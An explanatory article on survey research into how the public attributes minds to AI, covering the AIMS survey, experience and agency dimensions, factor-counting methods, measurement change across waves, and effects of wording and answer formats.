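# Can surveys track how the public attributes minds to AI over time?

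## What the surveys measure and how a trend can mislead

Mind attribution, which psychologists also call mind perception, is the judgment that something has mental capacities, such as thinking or feeling. People make such judgments about babies, pets, patients in a coma and gods, and researchers now ask the public to make them about artificial intelligence. Usually, survey respondents rate how far an AI system can plan, reason or feel pain, and researchers compare the average ratings between years, age groups or countries. An average of 40 out of 100 for "having feelings" describes what the public believes, but does not show whether any AI system feels anything.

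Much of this research sorts mental capacities into two groups. Experience covers capacities to feel and sense, such as pain, fear and joy. Agency covers capacities to think and act, such as planning, memory and self-control. A short survey scale may have only two items (single questions or statements) for each group. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) measured agency by asking to what extent an entity can make plans and work towards goals, and to what extent it can exercise self-control. Its experience items asked about physical or emotional pain and physical or emotional pleasure. Participants answered all four on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The same target (the thing respondents rate) can score differently on the two groups. Participants gave ChatGPT more agency than an inanimate object, but only about as much capacity for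 pleasure and pain as a rock.

The distinction between experience and agency comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, including a five-month-old baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Each visitor picked one of 18 capacities, such as planning (worded in the supplement as "making plans and working toward goal"), and marked on a five-point scale which character in each pair had more of it. Researchers had generally assumed that mind varies along a single dimension, but in 2,399 completed surveys Gray and colleagues found two groups of capacities that rose and fell together, which they named Experience and Agency. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. Visitors also thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death,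 and found it more painful to imagine harming characters with more experience. Because the survey only compared the characters with one another, it could not have detected a general rise in mind attribution. For that, researchers need ratings on an absolute scale, repeated over the years.

### The AIMS survey

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) supplies such ratings. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run it on US adults since 2021. Most of the questionnaire concerns moral and social attitudes, such as support for AI rights or fear of AI, but nine questions are about the minds of AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) gives their exact wording.

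Four of the nine are sliders that run from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Respondents use them to rate how much capacity current robots/AIs have for thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings. The first two capacities fall under agency and the last two under experience. Pauketat and colleagues shortened an earlier scale by Wang and Krumhuber to these four sliders, which they average into a single index. If both agency ratings rise by 8 points and the experience ratings stay the same, the index therefore rises by 4 points.

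Another four items come from an anthropomorphism scale, which measures the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Respondents rate to what extent the average robot has consciousness, the average computer a mind of its own, the average AI intentions and the average digital simulation emotions. Each answer runs from 0 to 10, and Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) add up the four answers in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* Each item pairs a different capacity with a different target, so a low answer on the last one could reflect a view about emotions or about simulations.

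The ninth question is whether any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient, with the answers yes, no and not sure. A person who thinks one system is sentient should answer yes even if they think all the others feel nothing. The share of yes answers and the average on the feeling sliders can therefore move in different directions.

Respondents see definitions of the main terms. Robots/AIs are defined as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, including problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. Sentience is defined as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences ...". The definitions that Pauketat and colleagues list do not cover the slider phrases, so each respondent has to decide what "thinking analytically" means for a machine.

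The first wave, or round of data collection, took place in November and December 2021 with 1,232 adults. Further waves followed in spring 2023 and late 2024, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports another in 2025. AIMS recruits new people for each wave and excludes anyone who took part before, so it is a repeated cross-section rather than a panel, in which researchers question the same people again. This design can show that the population average moved, but not that any particular person changed their mind. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that the second wave used the same method as the first, except for the codes that respondents entered for "never" and "already happened" in two forecasting questions. This change did not affect the mind items. Reading a trend requires stable wording, but even with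 stable wording, an answer of 40 may not mean the same thing in both years.

### From an attitude to an answer

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. Researchers infer it from items whose answers rise and fall together, and they call the inferred attitude a factor, or dimension. The standard model links the factor to the answer on one item by a straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

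The following example uses invented numbers for the "having feelings" slider. The attitude is a person's general readiness to attribute feeling to current AI. Its zero point is the average respondent in the first wave, and one unit is one standard deviation, the typical distance between a respondent and that average. The intercept, here 30, is the answer expected from someone at zero. The loading, here 12, is the number of points the expected answer rises with each unit of attitude. A person one unit above the average should therefore answer 30 + 12 × 1 = 42. If that person marks 47, the remaining 5 points are error, which covers everything else that affects this one answer, such as a careless drag of the slider or a film seen the night before.

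Averaging the answers in a wave largely cancels out the errors. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the mean of 1,200 answers has a standard error of about 0.9 points (30 divided by the square root of 1,200). That mean should be close to the intercept plus the loading times the average attitude, a total of 30 in this example. If the next wave's mean is 36, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the intercept, the loading or the average attitude could have changed, and the two means alone don't show which.

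### Five routes from 30 to 36

Organisational psychologists met this problem in the 1970s, when they gave employees the same questionnaire before and after a training programme. In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change, which they called alpha, beta and gamma. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces the definitions.

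Alpha change is a change in the level of the thing measured, while the measuring instrument keeps its calibration and the concept stays the same. In the example, the average attitude rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises the average slider response from 30 to 36 (30 + 12 × 0.5). Most readers assume that a trend line shows alpha change. In the organisational studies, the thing measured was usually a state of affairs at work. In AIMS it is the respondents' own belief, so a change in its level counts as alpha change whatever the cause. The belief could strengthen because AI has become more capable, or only because people have watched more science fiction.

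People can also start using a scale differently while their belief stays the same, which is called beta change or recalibration. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) describes a respondent who rates a behaviour as 2 and later rates identical behaviour as 3. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, learns what terrible pain is like, and rates the same back pain at 3. Similarly, a person who once rated a voice assistant at 60 for thinking analytically might rate it at 35 after watching a chatbot write a working program, even though they had learned nothing new about the assistant.

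Bedeian and colleagues treat recalibration as a linear change, in which the new answer equals *a* + *b* × the old answer. If *b* is 1, every answer shifts by *a*, so with *a* = 6 the average rises from 30 to 36 although no belief has changed. If *b* differs from 1, the distances between scale points also stretch or shrink. Substituting this formula into the measurement equation gives a new intercept of *a* + *b* × 30 and a new loading of *b* × 12. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.8, the intercept becomes 34 and the loading 9.6.

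Recalibration can also hide a change. If stronger belief adds 6 points while a stricter idea of "very much" takes 6 away, the trend is flat even though belief has changed. Bedeian and colleagues proposed estimating *a* and *b* by having each person also rate an ideal state of affairs at both times, assuming that the ideal had not changed. The procedure needs answers from the same people at both times, which a repeated cross-section does not provide.

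Gamma change occurs when respondents redefine the concept itself. Bedeian and colleagues give the example of "peer leadership", which managers may understand differently after a course on the subject, making a comparison of their scores before and after virtually meaningless. The AIMS item "being rational" looks vulnerable to this. A respondent in 2021 may have taken it to mean following rules without error, while a respondent some years later may take it to mean giving sensible advice. If so, the attitude term in the equation refers to a different attitude in each wave, and subtracting 30 from 36 compares unlike things.

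Anthis and colleagues regard respondents' differing interpretations of the terms as part of what they hope to measure. This is reasonable for a single wave, since what people mean by "feelings" in a machine is part of public opinion about machines, but it is harder to accept for a trend. The average could rise because people use "feelings" more loosely or because they are more firmly convinced that AI has them. These explanations would support different conclusions about how people will treat AI, and the average alone can't distinguish between them.

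Researchers have found it hard to tell beta from gamma change in real data. Golembiewski and Billingsley conceded in 1980 that they could not specify what counted as beta change under the original paper's procedure. Schmitt and colleagues applied three later techniques to ratings that 110 students gave their instructor twice during a course. Two techniques led to reasonably similar conclusions, and the third led to rather different ones.

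Researchers also disagree about which statistical sign indicates which kind of change. Schmitt and colleagues took a changed loading as evidence of beta change. Health researchers, who call these problems response shift, tend to read the signs differently. In *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, a larger loading at follow-up means that an item has become more important to the concept, and a smaller intercept means that patients have recalibrated and now find it easier to give a low score. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* adds that a change in which items belong to which factor signals a new understanding of the concept. But under the straight line of Bedeian and colleagues, stretching the scale also alters the loading, so a changed loading alone cannot show which kind of change occurred. Vanier and colleagues instead define response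 shift by its effect, saying that it occurs whenever change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the scores. They distinguish it from random error because it is systematic, which also means that a larger sample does not remove it.

The AI that people picture may also change, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the 1976 labels. Suppose everyone rates a robot vacuum cleaner 30 for having feelings and a chatbot 42, and nobody ever changes either rating. If all respondents in the first wave think of the vacuum cleaner, and half of those in the next wave think of the chatbot instead, the average rises from 30 to 36. Real systems differ enough for this to matter. Ladak and colleagues had 975 people rate 14 AI systems alongside other entities. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, was rated highest of the AI systems on agency, about level with a chicken.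 The robot dog Jennie was rated highest of them on experience, though far below an ant.

AIMS respondents rate "current robots/AIs", which the first wave specified as "those that exist in 2021". The question is deliberately tied to the year of the survey, so later waves cover newer systems, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the first two waves. A higher average may therefore reflect real opinions about new machines rather than a greater willingness to see a mind in any given machine.

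Every AIMS wave surveys new people, so part of a change between waves can come from who answers. If a quarter of the second sample were enthusiasts at two units above zero and everyone else were at zero, the average attitude would be 0.5 and the slider would again read 36. To limit this, the polling company Ipsos filled quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the AIMS researchers weighted the answers to match the census. Such weights adjust for the listed traits but may miss others. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis also put the AIMS questions to a sample from the online research platform Prolific, and its answers differed from those of the Ipsos sample on most items (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). If one wave had come from Ipsos and the next from Prolific, the difference would have looked like a change in public opinion.

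## Deciding how many dimensions of mind to score

The AIMS researchers average their four sliders into one index, while Ladak and colleagues score agency and experience separately. Anyone who builds a repeated survey has to make the same choice, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. Ladak and colleagues mention models with one, three and five dimensions but use two. *Perceived AGI* (2026) proposes four as a working basis for engineers but calls the number "genuinely unsettled". Researchers disagree partly because they count dimensions by different rules and ask people to rate different things.

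### How researchers count dimensions

To count dimensions, analysts start with the correlations between items. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two AIMS sliders on thinking correlate at 0.7, as do the two on feeling, and that each thinking slider correlates at 0.3 with each feeling slider. Analysts usually rescale every item to a variance of 1, so four items have a total variance of 4. An eigenvalue is the amount of that total that one dimension accounts for. Here the largest is 1 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.3, for a dimension on which all four sliders rise together. The second is 1 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, for a contrast between people who rate thinking high relative to feeling and people who do the reverse. The other two are 0.3 each, which brings the total to 4.

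Kaiser's rule, from 1960, is to keep every dimension with an eigenvalue greater than 1, because a useful dimension should account for more variance than a single item. In this example, the rule keeps two dimensions. If the thinking and feeling sliders correlated at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 2.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the rule would keep only one.

Chance correlations are a more serious problem. When items are completely unrelated in the population, every eigenvalue there equals 1, but in a sample some items correlate by accident, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1 and others below it. As Malle points out in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019), the rule therefore keeps too many dimensions when a survey has many items. If 100 people answered 60 items at random, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 3. In the scree test, another traditional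 method, researchers plot the eigenvalues in descending order, draw a straight line through the smallest ones and keep those above the line. It is not always clear where the line should go.

Parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those that chance produces. The analyst shuffles the answers to each item among the respondents, so that every item keeps its average and spread but loses any systematic relation to the others. The analyst then calculates the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, repeats the process hundreds of times, and records the typical size of the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on. A dimension counts if its real eigenvalue is at least as large as the typical shuffled eigenvalue of the same rank, and the count stops at the first one that falls short. With 1,200 respondents and only four sliders, all the chance eigenvalues lie close to 1, so parallel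 analysis and Kaiser's rule nearly always agree. The two methods differ widely when questionnaires are long and samples are small, as they do in Malle's own data.

| Respondents | Items | What they judged | Kaiser's rule and scree test | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 28 | Capacities of one of 16 agents | 4 | 3 |
| 415 | 54 | Capacities of an adult, a small child, a cat or a robot | 5 | 3 |
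| 100 | 60 | Capacities they would want in a home robot | 6 to 13 | 3 to 4 |
| 99 | 41 | Capacities they would want in a home robot | 5 to 8 | 2 to 3 |
| 304 | 42 | Capacities of an adult, a small child or a robot | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| 159 | 42 | Capacities they would want in a home or military robot | 6 to 8 | 3 |

The older rules for choosing the number of dimensions gave between 3 and 13, while parallel analysis gave 2 to 4. The highest count came from the 100 people who answered 60 items, where chance should inflate the count most.

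### Thirteen characters, eighteen capacities

Gray and colleagues applied the "greater than 1" rule to a very small table. Because each survey covered only one capacity, they could not correlate one person's ratings of pain and planning. They instead averaged the ratings of each character on each capacity, which produced a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. The first dimension had an eigenvalue of 15.85 and the second 1.46, and no other exceeded 1.

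In a table this small, the rule will almost always keep a second dimension. Thirteen points can vary around their average in at most 12 independent directions, just as two points always lie on a line, so at most 12 eigenvalues can be above zero. Eighteen rescaled capacities have 18 units of variance, so those 12 eigenvalues average 18 / 12 = 1.5 even if every number in the table is random. The second dimension's eigenvalue, 1.46, is slightly below that average. Parallel analysis would be stricter, because the second-largest eigenvalue in random tables of this size is typically about 3. In a related objection, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) noted in *Varieties of experience* that guidelines recommend far more observations than variables, and that nobody should expect much more than one dimension from 13 rows and 18 columns.

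Comparing the second dimension with pure noise understates it, though, because the first dimension leaves so little variance for the others. The eigenvalues must add up to 18 and the first is 15.85, leaving 2.15 for the other 11. The second accounts for 1.46, or 68% of that remainder, whereas the largest of 11 chance eigenvalues would typically make up about a quarter. The second dimension is therefore probably real, even though Kaiser's rule was poor evidence for it. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, also repeated the study with 248 people and again found two dimensions much like experience and agency.

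Experience and agency are about equally large in Gray and colleagues' data after rotation, which leaves the characters where they are and moves each axis closer to a cluster of capacities. Squaring and adding the loadings in their supplement gives 8.7 units for experience and 8.6 for agency, and in the replication the two dimensions accounted for 42% and 39% of the variance. The two eigenvalues have also been misunderstood, because Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, which makes agency look minor. Given the loadings, those percentages must describe the dimensions before rotation, when the first was something like "more mind" in general.

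In the same loadings, some items separate experience from agency much better than others. Hunger loads at 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control shows almost the reverse pattern. But consciousness and pride both load at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so a survey that used "consciousness" as an experience item would measure agency almost as much.

### Body, heart and mind, and other counts

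Weisman and colleagues suspected that Gray's method showed how people compare characters, but not how they think mental capacities fit together. In their main studies, each participant rated 40 capacities from 0 to 6. In the first study, 405 participants rated either a beetle or a robot, and a replication had 406 participants. In another study, 400 participants rated the beetle and the robot side by side. A further 431 each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult.

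All four studies produced three dimensions. The body dimension included hunger, pain and fear, the heart dimension included embarrassment, guilt and telling right from wrong, and the mind dimension included remembering, seeing and working toward a goal. Gray had grouped self-restraint and memory under agency, but in these studies self-restraint belonged to the heart dimension and memory to the mind dimension. A factor counted as a dimension if it had an eigenvalue above 1, explained more than 5% of the total variance and had at least one item that loaded more strongly on it than on any other factor. These criteria are partly arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend on them. The first study's eigenvalues were 15.37, 4.36 and 3.09, while random answers from 405 people to 40 items would give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.7.

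The longer list of capacities does not by itself explain the third dimension. When Weisman and colleagues tested all 40 capacities with 549 people in Gray's format of pairwise comparisons, they found two dimensions, close to agency and experience. They concluded that the study design made the difference. But as in the original study, each person considered only one capacity, and the analysis used averages for 13 characters. Because the test kept both features, it cannot show which matters more.

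Malle also found three dimensions, but grouped the capacities differently. The affect dimension combines bodily states such as hunger with emotions such as anger and joy. The second dimension, moral and mental regulation, covers values, shame, deliberation and choice, and the third, reality interaction, covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. The five-dimension model comes from the same work but has weaker support, because it appeared only when people said which capacities they would want a robot to have. Parallel analysis suggested three dimensions there too, but they mixed items that had been separate in the other studies, so Malle added a fourth dimension and then a fifth until the groups made sense. Affect then split into a negative part and a positive, social part, and moral cognition separated from social cognition.

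Malle turned this into a 20-item scale that researchers can score as three or five dimensions. *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for human–robot interaction research, lists four items for each of the five dimensions. According to the entry, Malle reported no test of validity, such as whether the scores predict the outcomes they should. There is little reason to score all five dimensions in trackers, since they measure what people think AI systems can do now rather than what people would like them to do.

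The evidence for a single dimension comes from a design that favours finding one. In four experiments in Sydney, each with 37 to 156 participants, undergraduates rated each of at least 40 entities, including rocks, chairs, institutions, animals and people of different ages, on six to nine capacities, such as memory, self-control and hunger. The experimenters averaged the ratings across students and applied nine methods of counting dimensions. Eight methods indicated one dimension in the first two experiments, and all nine did in the other two.

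That first dimension accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance, slightly less than the 88% in Gray's table before rotation. The two sets of averages therefore look much alike, and much of the difference in the number of dimensions comes from the rules for counting them. The Sydney design also left little variance for a second dimension. With six capacities and a first dimension at 80%, only about 1.2 units remain. And when a list includes both rocks and adults, the difference between having a mind and having none outweighs finer distinctions.

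Two dimensions can also emerge without Gray's pairwise comparisons. McMurtrie (2023), in *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, gave 181 people a scale of mental capacities, applied several criteria for the number of factors and found two. Changing the target can produce other divisions. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, US adults rated infants and children of different ages, and their ratings separated social connection, such as love and humour, from negative affect, such as distress and frustration. The paper reports no obvious precedent for these two factors, although bodily sensation and cognition also separated in every solution.

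### Differences between entities and differences between people

Most of these results describe differences between entities, while a survey that tracks opinion about AI has to describe differences between people. These two kinds of difference can have quite different structures. In a primary school, average shoe size and average vocabulary rise together from one year group to the next because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the two may be unrelated among children of exactly the same age. Likewise, ratings of hunger and joy can rise together from a rock to a frog to an adult human, even if the people who attribute more joy to a particular robot do not attribute more hunger to it.

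Gray's study and the Sydney experiments averaged ratings across participants, which removes disagreements between people before the analysis begins. Weisman and colleagues analysed individual answers, but they pooled the ratings of beetles and robots, so their correlations also reflect differences between the two entities. In their first study, "doing computations" loaded at −0.73 on the body dimension, so participants who gave high ratings for hunger tended to give low ratings for computing, probably because some were rating the beetle and others the robot. If everyone agreed that beetles get hungry and cannot compute, and that robots compute and never get hungry, the pooled correlation would be −1, even though there would be no disagreement within either group to analyse.

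Weisman and colleagues originally planned to analyse the beetle and the robot separately, but later judged that plan flawed because a separate analysis can only detect capacities on which people disagree about the same entity. Their objection makes sense for a general theory of how people understand minds, but the scores in a tracker with one target have to summarise that disagreement. When the researchers ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable finding was a distinction between emotional experience and perception, so someone who thinks a robot can see or hear may not think it can be happy.

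### How ratings of language models divide

The most direct evidence on current AI comes from a supplement to AIMS. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) asked 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 to what extent current large language models, "like ChatGPT", have each of 14 capacities. Four were the usual AIMS sliders. The other ten, based partly on a paper about aligning AI with human goals, included self-awareness, seeking power, deciding their own goals and being friendly with humans.

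The researchers tested models with one, two and three factors. One measure of how badly a model fits is the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), which compares the correlations that the model implies with those in the data:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² measures the total mismatch, N is the number of respondents and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters in the model. Fourteen items have 91 correlations between them, and a one-factor model estimates 14 loadings, so df is 77. With a χ² of 2,651, the RMSEA is √[(2,651 − 77) / (77 × 1,098)] = 0.174, more than twice the 0.08 that Pauketat and colleagues take as the limit for good fit. Two factors lower the RMSEA to 0.117 and three lower it to 0.060. Adding factors always reduces χ², so better fit alone can't determine how many to use, but a scree plot and parallel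 analysis also supported three.

The largest factor, cognitive–relational, combines being rational (loading 0.85) and thinking analytically (0.79) with being friendly with humans (0.85) and maintaining human-safe goals (0.87). The self-direction factor consists mainly of seeking power (0.86), having their own motivations (0.85) and deciding their own goals (0.74). The affective–experiential factor consists of having feelings (0.67) and experiencing emotions (0.64).

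The traditional idea of agency, a capacity to think and act, includes both being rational and having one's own goals. Here, however, people who think a language model is rational do not necessarily think it has goals of its own. Self-control, which had the strongest agency loading in Gray's study, groups with friendliness and rationality (0.50) and is more weakly linked to self-direction (0.32).

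These three factors warrant caution. Self-direction could hardly have appeared without questions about power and goals, and only two items define the feeling factor. Some of the grouping may also reflect approval rather than beliefs about capacities. Friendliness, safe goals and upholding human values are all favorable traits, while seeking power is closer to an unfavorable one. People who like language models may rate the whole first group highly.

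In a later set of experiments, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) had US adults rate a fictional assistant called Corion on six-item scales for mind, autonomy and sentience. Exploratory analyses also found three dimensions, with autonomy and sentience distinguishable. But the mind and sentience scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.89, so the general mind scale was largely a second measure of sentience.

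This is weaker evidence for a tracker than it appears, because participants had read different descriptions of Corion. It was sentient or autonomous in some descriptions but not in others, and this affected the ratings so strongly that participants were in effect rating different AIs. As with the beetle and the robot, part of the structure comes from differences between targets, and in two of the four experiments the researchers had varied autonomy and sentience independently.

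### Choosing the scores and keeping them

A single score is simple, and the researchers themselves often use one. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis average all 14 language-model items into one index, although one factor fitted their data badly. Judging by the loadings, nine items belong to the cognitive–relational group, three to self-direction and two to feeling. If the public attributed 14 points more feeling and emotion to language models, a large change, the index would rise by only 2 points. A rise of about 3 points on the nine cognitive–relational items would have the same effect. Changes in opposite directions could leave the index unchanged.

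Scoring thinking (agency) and feeling (experience) separately preserves differences that a single average can hide. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at places like community fairs and a museum to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. Beforehand, participants rated the agency of AI in general at 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7, and its experience at 2.31. An average of 3.3 would describe neither belief. The two ratings also predicted different views of the companion. People who attributed more agency to AI saw more potential for the companion to inspire or improve them, while those who attributed more experience saw more potential for feeling in step with it.

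Two scores still hide some distinctions. Weisman's participants readily agreed that a robot can sense temperatures and see things, which are forms of experience, but rejected free will and moral judgement, which are forms of agency. For language models, the most serious omission is probably self-direction. A combined agency score could stay flat if people came to see chatbots as more competent but less likely to have goals of their own.

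Adding a third score lengthens the questionnaire and makes comparison with older surveys harder. Researchers would also have to choose which three dimensions to use, since body, heart and mind differ from Malle's three, and neither set matches the language-model factors. The four original AIMS sliders cannot provide a third score, and they can barely test whether two is the right number. Four items have only six correlations, and a model with two related factors estimates five parameters from them, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing its fit.

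Current evidence suggests that the safest minimum is to score two dimensions, agency and experience. A distinction between thinking and feeling has appeared in comparisons of characters, in individual ratings and in ratings of language models. A new survey with room for a few more questions should add a separate self-direction score, built from items about goals and motivations. That score should remain provisional until other researchers find the same factor with different items.

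However many dimensions researchers choose, they need to fix that number and the items that belong to each score before they compare waves. If they recounted the dimensions at each wave, small shifts in the correlations could change the scoring. In the invented slider example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in one set of correlations turned two dimensions into one.

Individual items can also move from one factor to another. In the language-model data, self-awareness loads at 0.39 on the cognitive–relational factor and 0.38 on the self-direction factor, so a new sample could easily reverse the order. Suppose that in both waves the three main self-direction items average 30 out of 100 and self-awareness averages 42. If the analysts add self-awareness to the self-direction score in the second wave, that score rises from 30 to 33 even though nobody's answers have changed.

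Choosing the number of dimensions after seeing the data also makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who can try one overall index, then two scores, then three has six chances to find a significant change. If the six tests were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. Real scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

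Researchers can settle the scoring with a pilot sample or the first wave, publish it before the next wave, and apply it unchanged to every wave. If they also publish the average for each item, others can recalculate the whole series under a different scoring model.

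## Wording the questions and the answer options

Even when researchers fix the scores in advance, a trend depends on the exact words respondents see. A new verb, definition, answer scale or preceding question can change the result even if beliefs stay the same.

### What people mean by "thinks" and "feels"

People say that a satnav thinks they are in a river, or that a printer hates them, without believing that either has a mind. Survey respondents can read mental verbs in the same figurative way. They can also read them as descriptions of behaviour, so that a program "thinks analytically" if it solves problems step by step, whatever happens inside it. Or they can read them literally, as claims that the program has thoughts. Two people who agree that a chatbot solves hard problems and has no inner life might rate it 90 and 10 for thinking analytically, because one goes by behaviour and the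 other takes the phrase literally.

As AI systems get better at solving problems, respondents who judge thinking by behaviour should rate them higher on it, while those who take the word literally may see no reason to. A rising average could therefore mean only that people have noticed better performance. Respondents are less likely to interpret "having feelings" as a description of behaviour, although some might still give a chatbot a higher rating for writing sympathetic messages.

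A plain statement such as "this chatbot is conscious" is no easier to interpret. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that someone who says this might have. Some speakers don't treat the statement as true. A company may make it to attract customers (strategic pretence), a survey respondent may give it as the expected answer (conformist affirmation), and a member of a chatbot fan forum may use it to show loyalty to the group (allegiance affirmation). Other people treat the chatbot as conscious only in imagination, as they would a cartoon character, or accept the idea as a working assumption, for instance out of caution. The remaining five attitudes are an "in-between" belief that a person has only partly absorbed into their thinking, full belief with bias, full belief without bias, and two kinds of delusion.

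Conformist affirmation is probably the most troublesome of these for a tracker. Peters notes that the media often describe chatbots in psychological terms, which can make "yes" look like the correct answer. If such language spreads, the share of yes answers could rise with no change in belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* accepts that some attributions are harmless fun or roleplay, but argues that a significant number of users may really mean it. A single survey item cannot show how many do. It could help to ask those who attributed feelings to AI whether they think it really feels something or only acts as if it does.

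Respondents may also credit a machine with mental abilities and still deny that it has a mind. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people in total watched or interacted with the same humanoid robot. Participants rated 20 of its capacities from 1 to 7 on Malle's scale, and answered yes or no when asked whether it had "a mind". Saying yes was moderately linked to high ratings for affective capacities, such as feeling happy. The link with perceiving and acting was weak at best, and ratings for social and moral capacities, such as telling right from wrong, did not significantly predict the answer.

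Koban and Banks suggest that people may refuse to say a robot has a mind because they reserve the word "mind" for things that are natural or have a soul. They also suggest that some people deny machines a mind because they know that treating a machine socially breaks a norm, and that this reluctance may fade as norms change. Yes answers would then rise because people had become less embarrassed to give them. A tracking survey that replaced its capacity ratings with one question about having a mind would therefore start a new series. All six studies used a robot with a body, so the links may differ for a text chatbot.

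### The definition on the page

AIMS defines sentience for respondents as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about a broader concept, subjective experience, which it defined as being able to experience the world from one point of view. Its examples included both perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure and pain.

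A robot that has a visual experience of a white wall but never feels good or bad about anything would have subjective experience under the second definition but would not be sentient under the first. The same person could therefore answer yes about it in one survey and no in the other without contradicting themselves. The choice of examples may also matter. Dreksler and colleagues warn that emphasising pleasure or pain may make people more sceptical.

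Definitions only help if respondents remember them, so it is sensible to repeat them in a long questionnaire, as Anthis and colleagues did on the AIMS pages where the terms appear. A definition can also conflict with the question it accompanies. The AIMS definition of robots/AIs covers entities that "may exist now or in the future", while the sliders concern current ones. Respondents who have just read about virtual copies of human brains may still be thinking of them when they rate what AI can do today, and naming a different kind of AI can change ratings by itself.

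### What a number on the scale means

In Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey of 300 US residents, 67% of respondents attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, one of the best-known figures in this field. They answered on a scale from 1 to 100. A later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, reuses that scale and gives its end points as "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences".

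The meaning of the numbers in between is unclear. In *Tool or conscious entity?*, an article in the University of Waterloo's student newspaper, Imprint, Colombatto described them as degrees of consciousness, from a little to as much as a human has. But Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* explained them as levels of confidence. Someone who marks 50 might therefore think that ChatGPT is half as conscious as a person, that there is an even chance it is conscious at all, or that the matter is too unclear to judge. It would be clearer to ask separately how likely the system is to have any experiences and how rich those experiences would be.

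Asking for probabilities removes some of this ambiguity, but the form of the question still affects the answers. Dreksler and colleagues gave some respondents fixed dates and asked how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by then. The public's median answer was 60% by 2100. Other respondents received fixed probabilities and named a year for each, and their median year for a 90% chance was 2075. The second group therefore appeared much more confident, even about an earlier date. Dreksler and colleagues think this group's forecasts may have been too early because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". The two groups differed largely at high probabilities. When the researchers fitted a complete forecast to each person's answers, the dates by which respondents expected a 50% chance did not differ significantly between the two forms.

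AIMS shows a similar effect of format. In 2021, respondents split between yes, no and not sure when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. Yet Pauketat and colleagues found that most respondents considered it likely when asked to rate the chance of AI being sentient within 100 years, which implies that it is possible. Presumably, some people chose "not sure" when it was offered but leaned towards "likely" when they had to give a number.

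### What to do with "not sure"

In the 2023 wave of AIMS, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing robots/AIs are sentient, 42.2% said that none are, and 39.0% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure makes belief look much more common:

18.8 / (18.8 + 42.2) = 18.8 / 61.0 = 30.8%

The same answers can therefore support a headline of 19% or 31%. The higher figure is correct as a share of people with a definite view. As an estimate for the whole public, it assumes that unsure people would divide in the same proportions as everyone else if they had to choose. The share of believers could range from 18.8%, if all the unsure leaned towards no, to 57.8%, if they all leaned towards yes. In a second AIMS format, 20.0% said that AI was already sentient, which is much closer to the lower headline figure.

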